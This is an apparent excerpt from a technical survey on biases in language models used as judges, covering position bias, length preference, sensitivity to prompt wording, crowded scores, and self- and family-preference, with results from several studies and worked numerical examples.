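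Suppose an unbiased judge would choose the better of two candidates 73% of the time. A judge that is equally able to recognize quality but has a p of 0.9 would choose it 96% of the time when it came first and 23% of the time when it came second. Averaging over the two orders removes the unfairness, but the better candidate then wins only 60% of the time. When Liu and colleagues tested the formula on real judges, using prompts held out from the fitting, the predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

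Their own method estimates each judge's position preference along with the quality of the candidates, so an analyst doesn't mistake a biased judge for one that can't tell good candidates from bad ones. The method needs many comparisons by the same judge, which a loop may accumulate over time but doesn't have in its first generation. It also helps little with a judge such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped judgements, so its choices give almost no information about quality.

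### Whether longer candidates win

Chen and colleagues measured how often the longer proposal won when the systems behind the two proposals had similar ratings.

| Quality rated | Experts chose the longer | Model judges chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

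Human experts therefore share the models' preference for length. The models favoured length more than the experts did on novelty and significance, and less on feasibility. The models' figures exclude ties and the experts' may not, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence that the models are more biased. The novelty result matters most for open-ended loops, and on novelty the experts came closest to having no preference about length.

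*Reliability without Validity* found almost no length effect in its 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for the whole group. By comparison, choosing the longer proposal 58.9% of the time corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.18. The near-zero figures come from chatbot answers under a single rubric, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against extending them to other tasks. The direction of the length effect can also change. The models in Blumer and colleagues' tests showed no length preference for baby names but tended to reject longer names for cities.

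*Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines creativity scores. In its main task, a model works through a future scenario in six steps and ends with an action plan. One of the plan's scores, Development, measures its level of detail. In the proposed method, one model takes notes on each answer, and the judges score the notes without seeing the answer. Compared with direct scoring, this method lowered the correlation between the plan's length and its Development score by 5.81%, while doing the analysis and scoring in a single call raised it by 0.82%.

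Both changes are small, and some correlation with length is legitimate because a more detailed plan usually takes more words. Chance-corrected agreement with human scores for Development rose from 0.17 to 0.51, and most of that improvement probably had little to do with length. The method used about three times as many tokens as direct scoring and took nearly six times as long.

### Separating length from content

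A longer candidate may win because of its length or because it contains more, and only an experiment that varies length and content separately can show which. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded some answers with filler and cut others short. A judge that favours length should prefer padded answers to the originals and complete answers to shortened ones, while a judge that responds to quality should prefer only the complete answers. Three judges preferred filler, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is indifference, and a Claude model slightly disliked it, at −0.12. All four usually recognised the complete answer, so a judge can favour length and still notice when something is missing.

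Judges can favour the more detailed answer even when the lengths are equal. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges of answers to questions about images. GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points more accurate when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was still 44.6 points after they equalised the lengths. The judge was rewarding detail, including invented detail. In *Tampered ML*, where the plans were almost equal in length, judges also sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it looked more specific.

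Length-adjusted rankings tackle the problem statistically. They build on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a score and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference. Chen and colleagues added a term for length:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + β(log Lᵢ − log Lⱼ))

Here s is a system's score, L is the length of its proposal in characters, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The strength of the preference for length, β, is estimated from the data. If β were 0.3, a proposal twice as long as an equally good rival would win 55% of the time, and the fitted scores would exclude that advantage. After this adjustment for length, the experts' rankings of the 24 systems correlated with the original rankings at 0.85 for novelty and 0.75 for specificity, so a fair number of systems changed rank.

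The adjustment needs no extra calls and creates no ties, but it doesn't distinguish padding from substance. Many of the low-ranked proposals read like abstracts, with no method or experimental plan, so the experts had good reason to mark them down. Treating length purely as bias reverses some of that penalty. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an alternative that compares each answer with a reference of similar length, and cites an analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. In a loop, the nearest equivalent would be to require all candidates to be about the same length before judging. That would remove the incentive to pad, though Zou and colleagues' results suggest it would leave most of the incentive to add impressive detail.

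## Tests that reword the question

A rewording test gives the same judge the same candidates with reworded instructions and counts how many verdicts change. The most detailed evidence on novelty comes from *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, in which Noy Sternlicht, Simra Shahid and colleagues varied one design choice at a time.

The test required ideas of known novelty, which came from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less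 novel ones, each presented as an abstract without its experimental results.

A second test set paired each of the same 154 novel ideas with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the research area and had one attempt. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the model's idea was less novel. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each idea. The professor chose the human-written idea in all 30, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong.

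The six judge models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, either decided whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference or chose the more novel of two ideas. The reference prompt defined novelty and told the judges not to count methods that merely combined familiar parts as novel. The verdict on a single idea was the majority of three calls. The verdict on a pair combined six calls, three with the ideas in each order, and a 3–3 split counted as a tie.

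### One deleted sentence

One alternative prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which one the reviewers had found novel. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the human-written idea over the model-written one, with ties counted as failures.

| Judge | Reference prompt | Reviewers mentioned | Reviewers not mentioned |
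|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Every judge did worse without the reviewers, but GPT-5.4 lost 52.6 points. It preferred the model-written idea on 4% of pairs with the first prompt and 49% with the second.

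GPT-5.4 chose the human-written idea in 144 of the 154 pairs with one prompt and in 63 with the other. Its verdict changed on 86 pairs, or 55.8%. If both prompts are meant to measure novelty, at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong. The judge is therefore unstable even if the labels are wrong, because label errors could change which prompt looks more accurate but not how often the two disagree.

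The same counts show that the error was systematic. With 86 changes and a net shift of 81, at most two pairs can have moved towards the human-written idea when the prompt left out the reviewers. Random error would have moved verdicts in both directions. Repeating the same prompt would therefore not have helped much.

It isn't clear why one sentence matters so much. Mentioning reviewers may lead a judge to look for the idea that resembles a real conference paper. To rule out differences in writing style, Sternlicht and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea as a short research plan consisting of a purpose and a mechanism. The gap for GPT-5.4 grew to 68 points. Style therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although a plan drawn from a real paper may still be recognisable because it is more specific.

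With the reference prompt, rewriting ideas as plans usually changed pairwise accuracy by only a few points, although Sonnet 4.5 lost 11.7 points on the pairs with model-written ideas. The format mattered more when combined with other changes. Asking GPT-5.4 which of two human-written ideas was novel, without mentioning reviewers, lowered its accuracy by about 7 points when it read abstracts and by 24 when it read plans.

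### Edits that help one judge and hurt another

Sternlicht and colleagues scored models' verdicts on individual ideas using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on the novel and the less novel ideas. Removing the warning about strung-together methods from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on human-written ideas by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. With the definition of novelty also removed, GPT-5.4 scored 5.2 points below its reference score, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.3 points above its own.

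Differences in strictness probably explain part of this. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4, with the reference prompt, called about 79 of the 299 human-written ideas novel, although 154 were labeled novel. Opus 4.6 called about 160 novel. Dropping a warning from the prompt is likely to make a judge more lenient, which would improve GPT-5.4's ratings because it was too strict, but worsen Opus 4.6's because its strictness was about right. A search loop that switched from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 and kept its prompt would have accepted about half as many of these ideas.

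The warning told judges not to reward combinations of existing methods. In the pairwise format, removing it made all six judges perform worse when one of the ideas was written by a model. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that language models tend to produce such combinations. OMNI's compound tasks are a simple version of the same problem.

The amount of computation mattered less than the wording. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from high to low reduced their scores on the pointwise test by at most about 7 points, and GPT-5.4's score rose by 6. Supplying related papers also had uneven effects. Two programs built to check novelty, which search the literature first, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest prompted judge and cost up to 32 times as much.

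### Ties, and choices between two models' ideas

With the reference prompt, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 35.1% of the pairs that included a model-written idea and Opus 4.5 on 18.2%, while the other four judges tied on 2.6% to 7.1%. A tie is a 3–3 split over six calls. It can mean the judge had no consistent preference or that it chose the same slot every time, so these rates mix lack of preference with position bias. Cutting the six calls to two raised GPT-5.1's tie rate from 7.1% to 14.9%.

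Ties also make some losses of accuracy look worse than they are. When the prompt no longer mentioned reviewers, Opus 4.6's accuracy on human-written pairs fell by 21 points, but its tie rate also rose from 11.0% to 35.7%. Counting each tie as half correct reduces the fall to 8.5 points. Much of the drop came from additional ties, which are less serious than choosing the wrong idea but still leave a loop without a winner.

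A loop usually has to choose between two model-written candidates. Sternlicht and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared ideas by Opus 4.5 with those by Sonnet 4.5, and ideas by GPT-5.4 with those by GPT-5.1. Each comparison had 154 pairs, and both ideas in a pair came from the same broad research area. Nobody knew which ideas were more novel, so the researchers measured how often a judge's verdicts changed when the prompt changed. Between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts changed, and the averages over the six judges were between 24% and 34%. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38.3% of pairs with the reference prompt and 66.9% with the prompt that mentioned reviewers. Ties counted as no win, so they may account for some of that gap.

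The OpenAI judges looked steadier. Across prompts, 13% to 25% of their individual verdicts changed, but many of the changes cancelled out, so their overall win rates moved by no more than 7.1 points. A loop doesn't benefit from this cancellation, because it keeps or discards candidates one at a time. Some of the changed verdicts may be random error, since the comparison has no baseline of repeated calls with an unchanged prompt.

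### Asking the opposite question

A judge that understands a question should reverse its answer when the question is reversed. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether solutions to practical puzzles, such as giving a pill to a stubborn dog with a few household objects, were "conventional", and then whether they were "unconventional". In about 20% of the evaluations, the two answers contradicted each other.

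That figure is weak evidence about wording, because the judges were also inconsistent with the same wording. In a separate check on 20 puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent across all three runs on only 40% of them. If those were yes-or-no verdicts, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so random error alone could produce the contradictions. Lu and colleagues also report that reversing the question changed the model's overall preference, which random error would not explain, but they don't say by how much. The models are also old by current standards.

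Larger tests on other material had similar results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the scoring criterion for 1,000 health conversations without changing the answers. The judge correctly reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of customer-support dialogues scored with Korean and English rules, found that agreement dropped when a rule was phrased as a negation, especially in Korean. In one example, the judge's explanation correctly identified the relevant behaviour, but its verdict was wrong because it applied the negated rule backwards.

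Search programs word this question differently. OMNI prompts a language model to identify which tasks are boring, while OMNI-EPIC prompts one to judge whether a task is interesting. The two prompts might not sort the same tasks in the same way.

### Crowded scores

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) asked seven models to score research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). The ideas came from ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical novelty scores, and each came with a list of related papers. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. The test set, called RINoBench, had 15 ideas whose correct score was 1, and no model gave any of them a 1. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same clustering in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro correctly scored any idea as a 1 or a 5.

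Many of the models' ratings should fall near the middle, because the reviewers' scores put 168 of the 277 test ideas at 3 or 4. But GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B were no more accurate, on average, than a judge that gave every idea the same middle score. GPT-5 was wrong by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.86 for a judge that always answered 3. Llama 3.3 70B was wrong by 1.04, compared with 1.03 for a judge that always answered 4. Schopf and colleagues reject average error as a measure because a judge can do well on it by staying near the middle.

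Schopf and colleagues also noticed that the models' written reasons were often better than their scores. In one case, Opus 4.5 called an idea's core components well established but still gave it a 3, while the reviewers' score was 1. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the human score from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. With open-weight models, the classifier reached macro-F1 scores of 20.0 to 25.2, compared with at most 17.1 for the six prompted models. It also used the ends of the scale more often.

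They conclude that models' beliefs about novelty are more accurate than the scores they give. The classifier had an advantage, though, because it learned from labelled examples how often each score occurs. Fine-tuning the models themselves helped less, so the labels probably don't explain the whole gain. The gain is still modest in absolute terms, since picking one of the five scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5 on this test set.

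*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites reports of similar crowding of scores in ratings of summaries and dialogues. But in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026), ChatGPT-4o used the whole scale when it rated unusual uses for everyday objects. Elaboration had a large effect in that study. The mean originality score of ChatGPT-4o's own responses fell from 3.49 to 2.06 when they were cut to the core idea.

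When a judge gives many candidates the same score, any loop that keeps candidates at or above a cutoff has a problem. Suppose a judge scores 100 candidates and gives a 2 to two of them, a 3 to 46, a 4 to 49 and a 5 to three (the numbers are invented). A cutoff of 4 keeps 52 candidates and a cutoff of 5 keeps three. No cutoff keeps only the best ten, because the scores don't distinguish between the 49 candidates that got a 4. If a new wording makes the judge slightly more lenient and half of the 3s become 4s, a cutoff of 4 keeps 75 candidates instead of 52. Averaging several calls produces scores between 3 and 4, but this only helps if the better candidates get a 4 more often.

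Most scores can also fall below the cutoff. Lu and colleagues kept film plots that scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Of 300 plots, half by people and half by language models, only 3 passed, all by people. The average score was 2.69 for people's plots and 2.02 for the models' plots, but nearly all of this difference lay below the cutoff. With a simpler prompt, the researchers had found that scores of 1 and 2 were rare. A cutoff chosen for one prompt may therefore let in almost everything, or almost nothing, with another.

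### What holding the prompt fixed achieves

The prompts in these experiments do not all ask the same question. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend each prompt only as one that a practitioner might reasonably choose. Predicting which idea reviewers called novel is different from deciding which idea is novel, so a judge could in principle give different answers to the two questions and be right both times. That can hardly explain GPT-5.4's 86 changed verdicts, given that the professor sided with the human-written idea in all 30 pairs. But it makes the 52.6-point gap a poor estimate of the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

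Tests with closer paraphrases find smaller effects. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how well 25 judges agreed with themselves when requests were reworded and when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the other three. The larger loss on the ordered scale is a further reason to distrust numerical scores of interest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared answers to ten questions under two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials of each. The answer that won most trials changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The sample is small, and the second prompt caused the most inconsistency on questions that were already close.

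Pairwise rating was fairly steady on human-written ideas but not on model-written ones. With ties worth half a point, GPT-5.4's accuracy on human-written ideas stayed between 78.2% and 85.4% across all six prompts. Removing the mention of reviewers lowered Opus 4.6's score by three times as many points as GPT-5.4's on human-written pairs, but by only about half as many when the pairs included model-written ideas. A developer who tested both judges on published papers would therefore have picked GPT-5.4, the less stable of the two in a loop that rates model-written ideas.

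The most practical reply is that a loop can use the same prompt throughout. This does remove one source of variation, since the judge gets the same instructions for every candidate in every generation, and a change in the acceptance rate can't come from an edit to the question. It also makes comparisons between runs fairer, if they use the same judge.

But a fixed prompt keeps whatever bias its wording introduces. If the prompt omits the warning about strung-together methods, the judge will tend to overrate such combinations in every generation, and the loop will build new candidates from them. Even with a fixed prompt, candidates can change in format or level of detail during the search, and the results with research plans show that a wording's effect can depend on format. If the developer replaces the judge with a newer model, the old prompt may have a different effect, just as the same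 instructions affected GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 differently.

The choice of question still matters, and a narrower one may work better. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel when experts did not. When the prompt instead asked how narrowly each question was tied to its source paper, the judges' answers closely matched the experts' view of which questions were non-obvious.

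## Tests that cross judges with the models they rate

Researchers use a crossed design to test whether a judge favours its own output or that of related models. Repeating, reordering or rewording a request doesn't test this, because the candidate's author stays the same. In a crossed design, several models answer the same prompts, and several judges, often the same models, rate every answer. The scores form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each generator. Favouritism should raise the scores in cells where the judge and generator are the same model or related ones.

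But a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, and a weak model may overrate its own answers and still score them below other models' answers. Some judges are also more lenient with every model. The raw grid of scores therefore can't show how much of a model's high score for itself is favouritism.

### A regression that allows for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these effects with a regression that predicts the score judge j gives an answer:

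score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ·relative + η + ε

S is the answer's quality according to human raters, and βⱼ is how strongly the judge's scores follow it. δⱼ is the judge's leniency. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ measures self-preference. "Relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ measures that family's preference for its own models. α is a baseline, η adjusts for the criterion being rated (helpfulness, completeness and so on), and ε is leftover error.

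Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The middle row of the table is an illustration from *Play Favorites*, and the other two rows use invented quality levels.

| Quality of judge's own answers | Quality of others' answers | Score for own | Score for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

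The judge's self-preference is the same in all three rows. Without the quality scores, the judge would look impartial when its own answers were weak and twice as biased as it is when they were strong. If λ were 0.10, an answer of quality 0.5 from a model related to the judge would score 0.50.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the equation to 5,364 answers by nine models, which also served as the judges. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, none of which was novelty. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

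The effects were small. Self-preference raised scores by about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size. The human scores were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. If S misses part of the real difference in quality, the regression can count that part as self-preference, especially in strong models. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with ratings by models from a family left out of the comparison, and the results were similar.

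### Comparing judges on the same candidates

The regression needs an outside score for every answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided that need by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. The study crossed judges and answers from four open-weight model families from 2024 in 9,312 pairwise judgements, and showed every pair in both orders. No judge rated its own output, so the experiment measures only judges' preference for their own model family.

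The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, with ties worth half.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges | That judge's average support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

All four families got more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama, an average of 6.7. This is a better test of bias than comparing one judge's support for different families, which also reflects how able the models are. The Qwen judge supported Qwen 16 points more than it supported other families, while the Yi judge supported Yi slightly less than the others, but Qwen was the strongest generator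 and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, that measure of bias had a correlation of 0.95 with ability.

Adjusting for length, similarity of style and estimated ability didn't reduce the effect, and neither did adding human verdicts on 248 pairs where two annotators agreed. The size of the effect is less certain, because it fell to 3.7 points when Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge.

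Position bias probably hides some of the preference. The judges chose different winners in the two orders for 55.4% of pairs, and these pairs counted as ties. On the remaining pairs, the average advantage was 21 points. This suggests that a loop that swaps the order and keeps only consistent verdicts may still leave a good deal of family preference. The 21 points isn't a corrected estimate, though, because the more consistent judges contributed more of those pairs.

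Llama judges favoured models from their own family here but not in *Play Favorites*. The two studies used different model versions and different formats. In *Play Favorites*, judges scored answers one at a time.

### Rating answers that are known to be wrong

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's work against lists of yes-or-no requirements. On two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdict, so passing a failed requirement was a mistake rather than a difference in taste. For each judge, they divided how often it made this mistake on its own work by how often it did so on work from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

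On coding problems, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On simple formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It passed very little faulty code by other models, so even a modest number of errors in judging its own code produces a large ratio.

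A strong model's bugs may also be harder for any judge to catch. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges were right about them, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B on medical requirements that both had failed. GPT-5 was 1.30 times as likely to pass its own answer, but the reference was a majority vote of models, because no program can check medical advice.

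Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. A judge that got a question wrong may fail to recognise the right answer even when another model wrote the wrong one. They therefore took cases in which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. Only the difference, 19.3 points, is self-preference. It was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

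Across the experiments, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The average includes judges that preferred the replacement to their own answer, which count as reductions of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

The self-preference that remained was larger in stronger models. On open-ended instructions it was about zero for the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, 4.9 points for the 7B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. Self-preference also shrank less on truthfulness questions than on mathematics or code. Both patterns are bad for open-ended loops, which tend to use strong judges on questions without a checkable answer. But the second pattern is less certain, because the labels for the subjective tasks came from other models.

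### What the favoured text has in common

If length explained self-preference, a loop could control it by fixing the length of candidates, but the evidence is mixed. Adding length to the regression in *Play Favorites* barely changed the estimates. In Pombal and colleagues' study, self-preference was stronger for longer outputs on the coding and medical benchmarks, possibly because long answers are harder to check.

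Familiarity is a better candidate explanation for why judges favor models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the judge assigned to each answer. Text by a model from the judge's family was about twice as probable per token as text by an unrelated model. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because whatever makes the text predictable might also raise the judge's rating.

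Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference when they compared texts of similar predictability. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical answers. Predictability therefore doesn't explain all of the self-preference, although little remained on the medical answers.

They also asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because the outputs a judge recognises may be the ones most typical of it, in which case familiarity could again be the cause.

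A preference for familiar text would be especially harmful in a search for novelty, because the candidates that a judge predicts most easily are, other things equal, the least surprising. However, none of these experiments collected novelty ratings, and a judge told to look for surprise might weigh familiarity differently.

### Creativity and novelty

In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's ideas. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each proposed 15 uses for each of five objects (a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip), 300 uses in all. One prompt asked for common uses, another asked for creative uses, and a third repeatedly pressed the model for something better. Every model then scored and ranked all the uses for creativity. The judges agreed closely,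 and Al Rabeyah and colleagues concluded that no model favoured its own ideas.

The published figures are too coarse to establish that, because they give each generator's average over all four judges and the spread between judges, but not the scores each judge gave its own output. When the judges scored 60 uses at a time, GPT-4o's uses averaged 2.68 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With that spread, one of the four judges could have scored them about 0.3 points higher than the other three did. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 was only 0.09, so an undetected self-preference could have decided which of them ranked higher.

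The material also gave judges little basis for favouring their own work. The prompts asked for five words and no adjectives, which removes most of a model's style and probably makes its work hard to recognise. Much of the agreement came from judges distinguishing ordinary uses, such as removing nail polish with a cotton swab, from odd ones, such as making a mop for a dolls' house. The study is fair evidence that self-preference doesn't outweigh large differences in creativity in very short texts. It is much weaker evidence about paragraph-long research ideas of similar quality.

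In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, model judges and experts disagreed about research questions. Two specialists compared 50 questions from published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background literature. They rated non-obviousness, one part of novelty, without knowing which questions GPT-5.5 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the same pairs.

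| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of pairs and the two model judges agreed with each other on 52%, but an expert and a judge agreed on only 22% to 40%. Each GPT-5.5 entry was the best of five attempts, which could inflate its win rate but can't explain why people and models disagreed about the same pairs.

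*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a milder result from a blind study of 26 pairs, each containing the version of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, so it did not generally prefer the rewrites. Access to related literature did not prevent those ten choices. Both texts in a pair developed the same idea, whereas GPT-5.5's questions usually took a different direction from the paper's. The comparison therefore tests whether a judge can tell an idea that has been through experiments from one that only reads well, not whether it favours a particular model's work.

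### Family preference or a shared taste

Judges may overrate model-written ideas, whichever model produced them. In the regression this would be an extra term, τⱼ·model, where "model" is 1 for a model-written candidate and 0 for a human-written one. If every candidate comes from a model, the term adds the same constant to all of a judge's scores, and the analysis can't distinguish it from leniency. The creativity study, *Play Favorites* and *Who Judges Matters* therefore could not have detected a shared taste for model-written ideas.

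*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge* makes it possible to estimate self-preference, because its Gemini and DeepSeek judges both compared questions by six generators, including themselves, with those from the papers. On non-obviousness, the Gemini judge preferred Gemini's best question to the paper's 69.7% of the time and DeepSeek's 63.9% of the time, a gap of 5.8 points. The DeepSeek judge also rated Gemini's questions above its own, with win rates of 52.8% and 49.5% against the paper's, a gap of 3.3 points. Without self-preference the two gaps would be the same, so the difference of about 2.5 points is the two judges' combined self-preference. Both judges gave their highest win rate to GPT-5.5, which belongs to neither family, so nearly all of the preference for generated questions was common to both judges.

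Gemini 3.1 Pro had reconstructed the papers' questions from the published text, so a model had worded both sides of every comparison. A preference for model-written prose therefore doesn't explain why the judges preferred the other questions. If the Gemini judge had favoured its own wording, it would have preferred the papers' questions, but it preferred the others more strongly than DeepSeek did.

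The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and tied too closely to one source. When the researchers removed the constraining instructions from Gemini's prompt, its questions became broader, but the Gemini judge's average score for their originality fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. In a new sample of 50 pairs, the DeepSeek judge preferred the generated question 40% of the time and the paper's 38%, so its bias had nearly disappeared. Both experts still preferred the paper's question in most pairs. The judges seem to reward a narrow kind of specificity that models produce when told to find gaps in the literature, and a different prompt can reduce this specificity.

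Sternlicht and colleagues' comparisons of human-written and model-written ideas support the same conclusion. With the reference prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred its own ideas to the human-written ones on about 25% of pairs, while GPT-5.1, from a different developer, preferred Sonnet's ideas on about 30%. Sonnet's low accuracy as a judge therefore came from its many ties rather than from favoring its own ideas. All six judges chose the human-written idea more often than the model-written one, so not all models prefer model-written ideas. Sonnet also had less to work with than GPT-5.5, which had five attempts and the source papers.

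### Panels of judges from different families

A common remedy is to average the ratings of judges from several developers. Suppose every judge overrates model-written ideas by 0.20, and judges from the same family as the candidate model overrate its ideas by a further 0.10. A single judge from that family then overrates the candidate by 0.30. A panel of five with one member from that family overrates it by 0.22, because averaging cuts the family bias from 0.10 to 0.02 but leaves the shared bias of 0.20 unchanged.

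Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. On code, GPT-5's self-preference ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 when the panel judged its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On formatting instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so most of the remaining 4.18 probably reflects bugs that judges from the other families also missed, which suggests that part of the original 20.15 was not favouritism.

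The judges shared errors. On coding tests that every generator had failed, the only correct verdict was "fail", so any agreement beyond chance about which items to pass came from shared mistakes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 on these items and 0.31 on the formatting instructions. If five judges each wrongly pass 20% of faulty candidates, a majority vote passes about 6% when their errors are independent and 20% when they all make the same errors.

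Averaged scores have a similar limit. If the errors of k equally noisy judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are as reliable as two independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above about 2.3. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli whose title, "Nine judges, two effective votes", describes a loss of that size.

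Requiring both judges to agree doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge* also counted a win for a generated question only if both judges scored it above the paper's question. GPT-5.5's questions still won 49.1% of the comparisons on non-obviousness. A loop with this rule would have accepted many questions that the experts thought obvious, and because the judges came from two different developers, their agreement would have made those choices look well founded.

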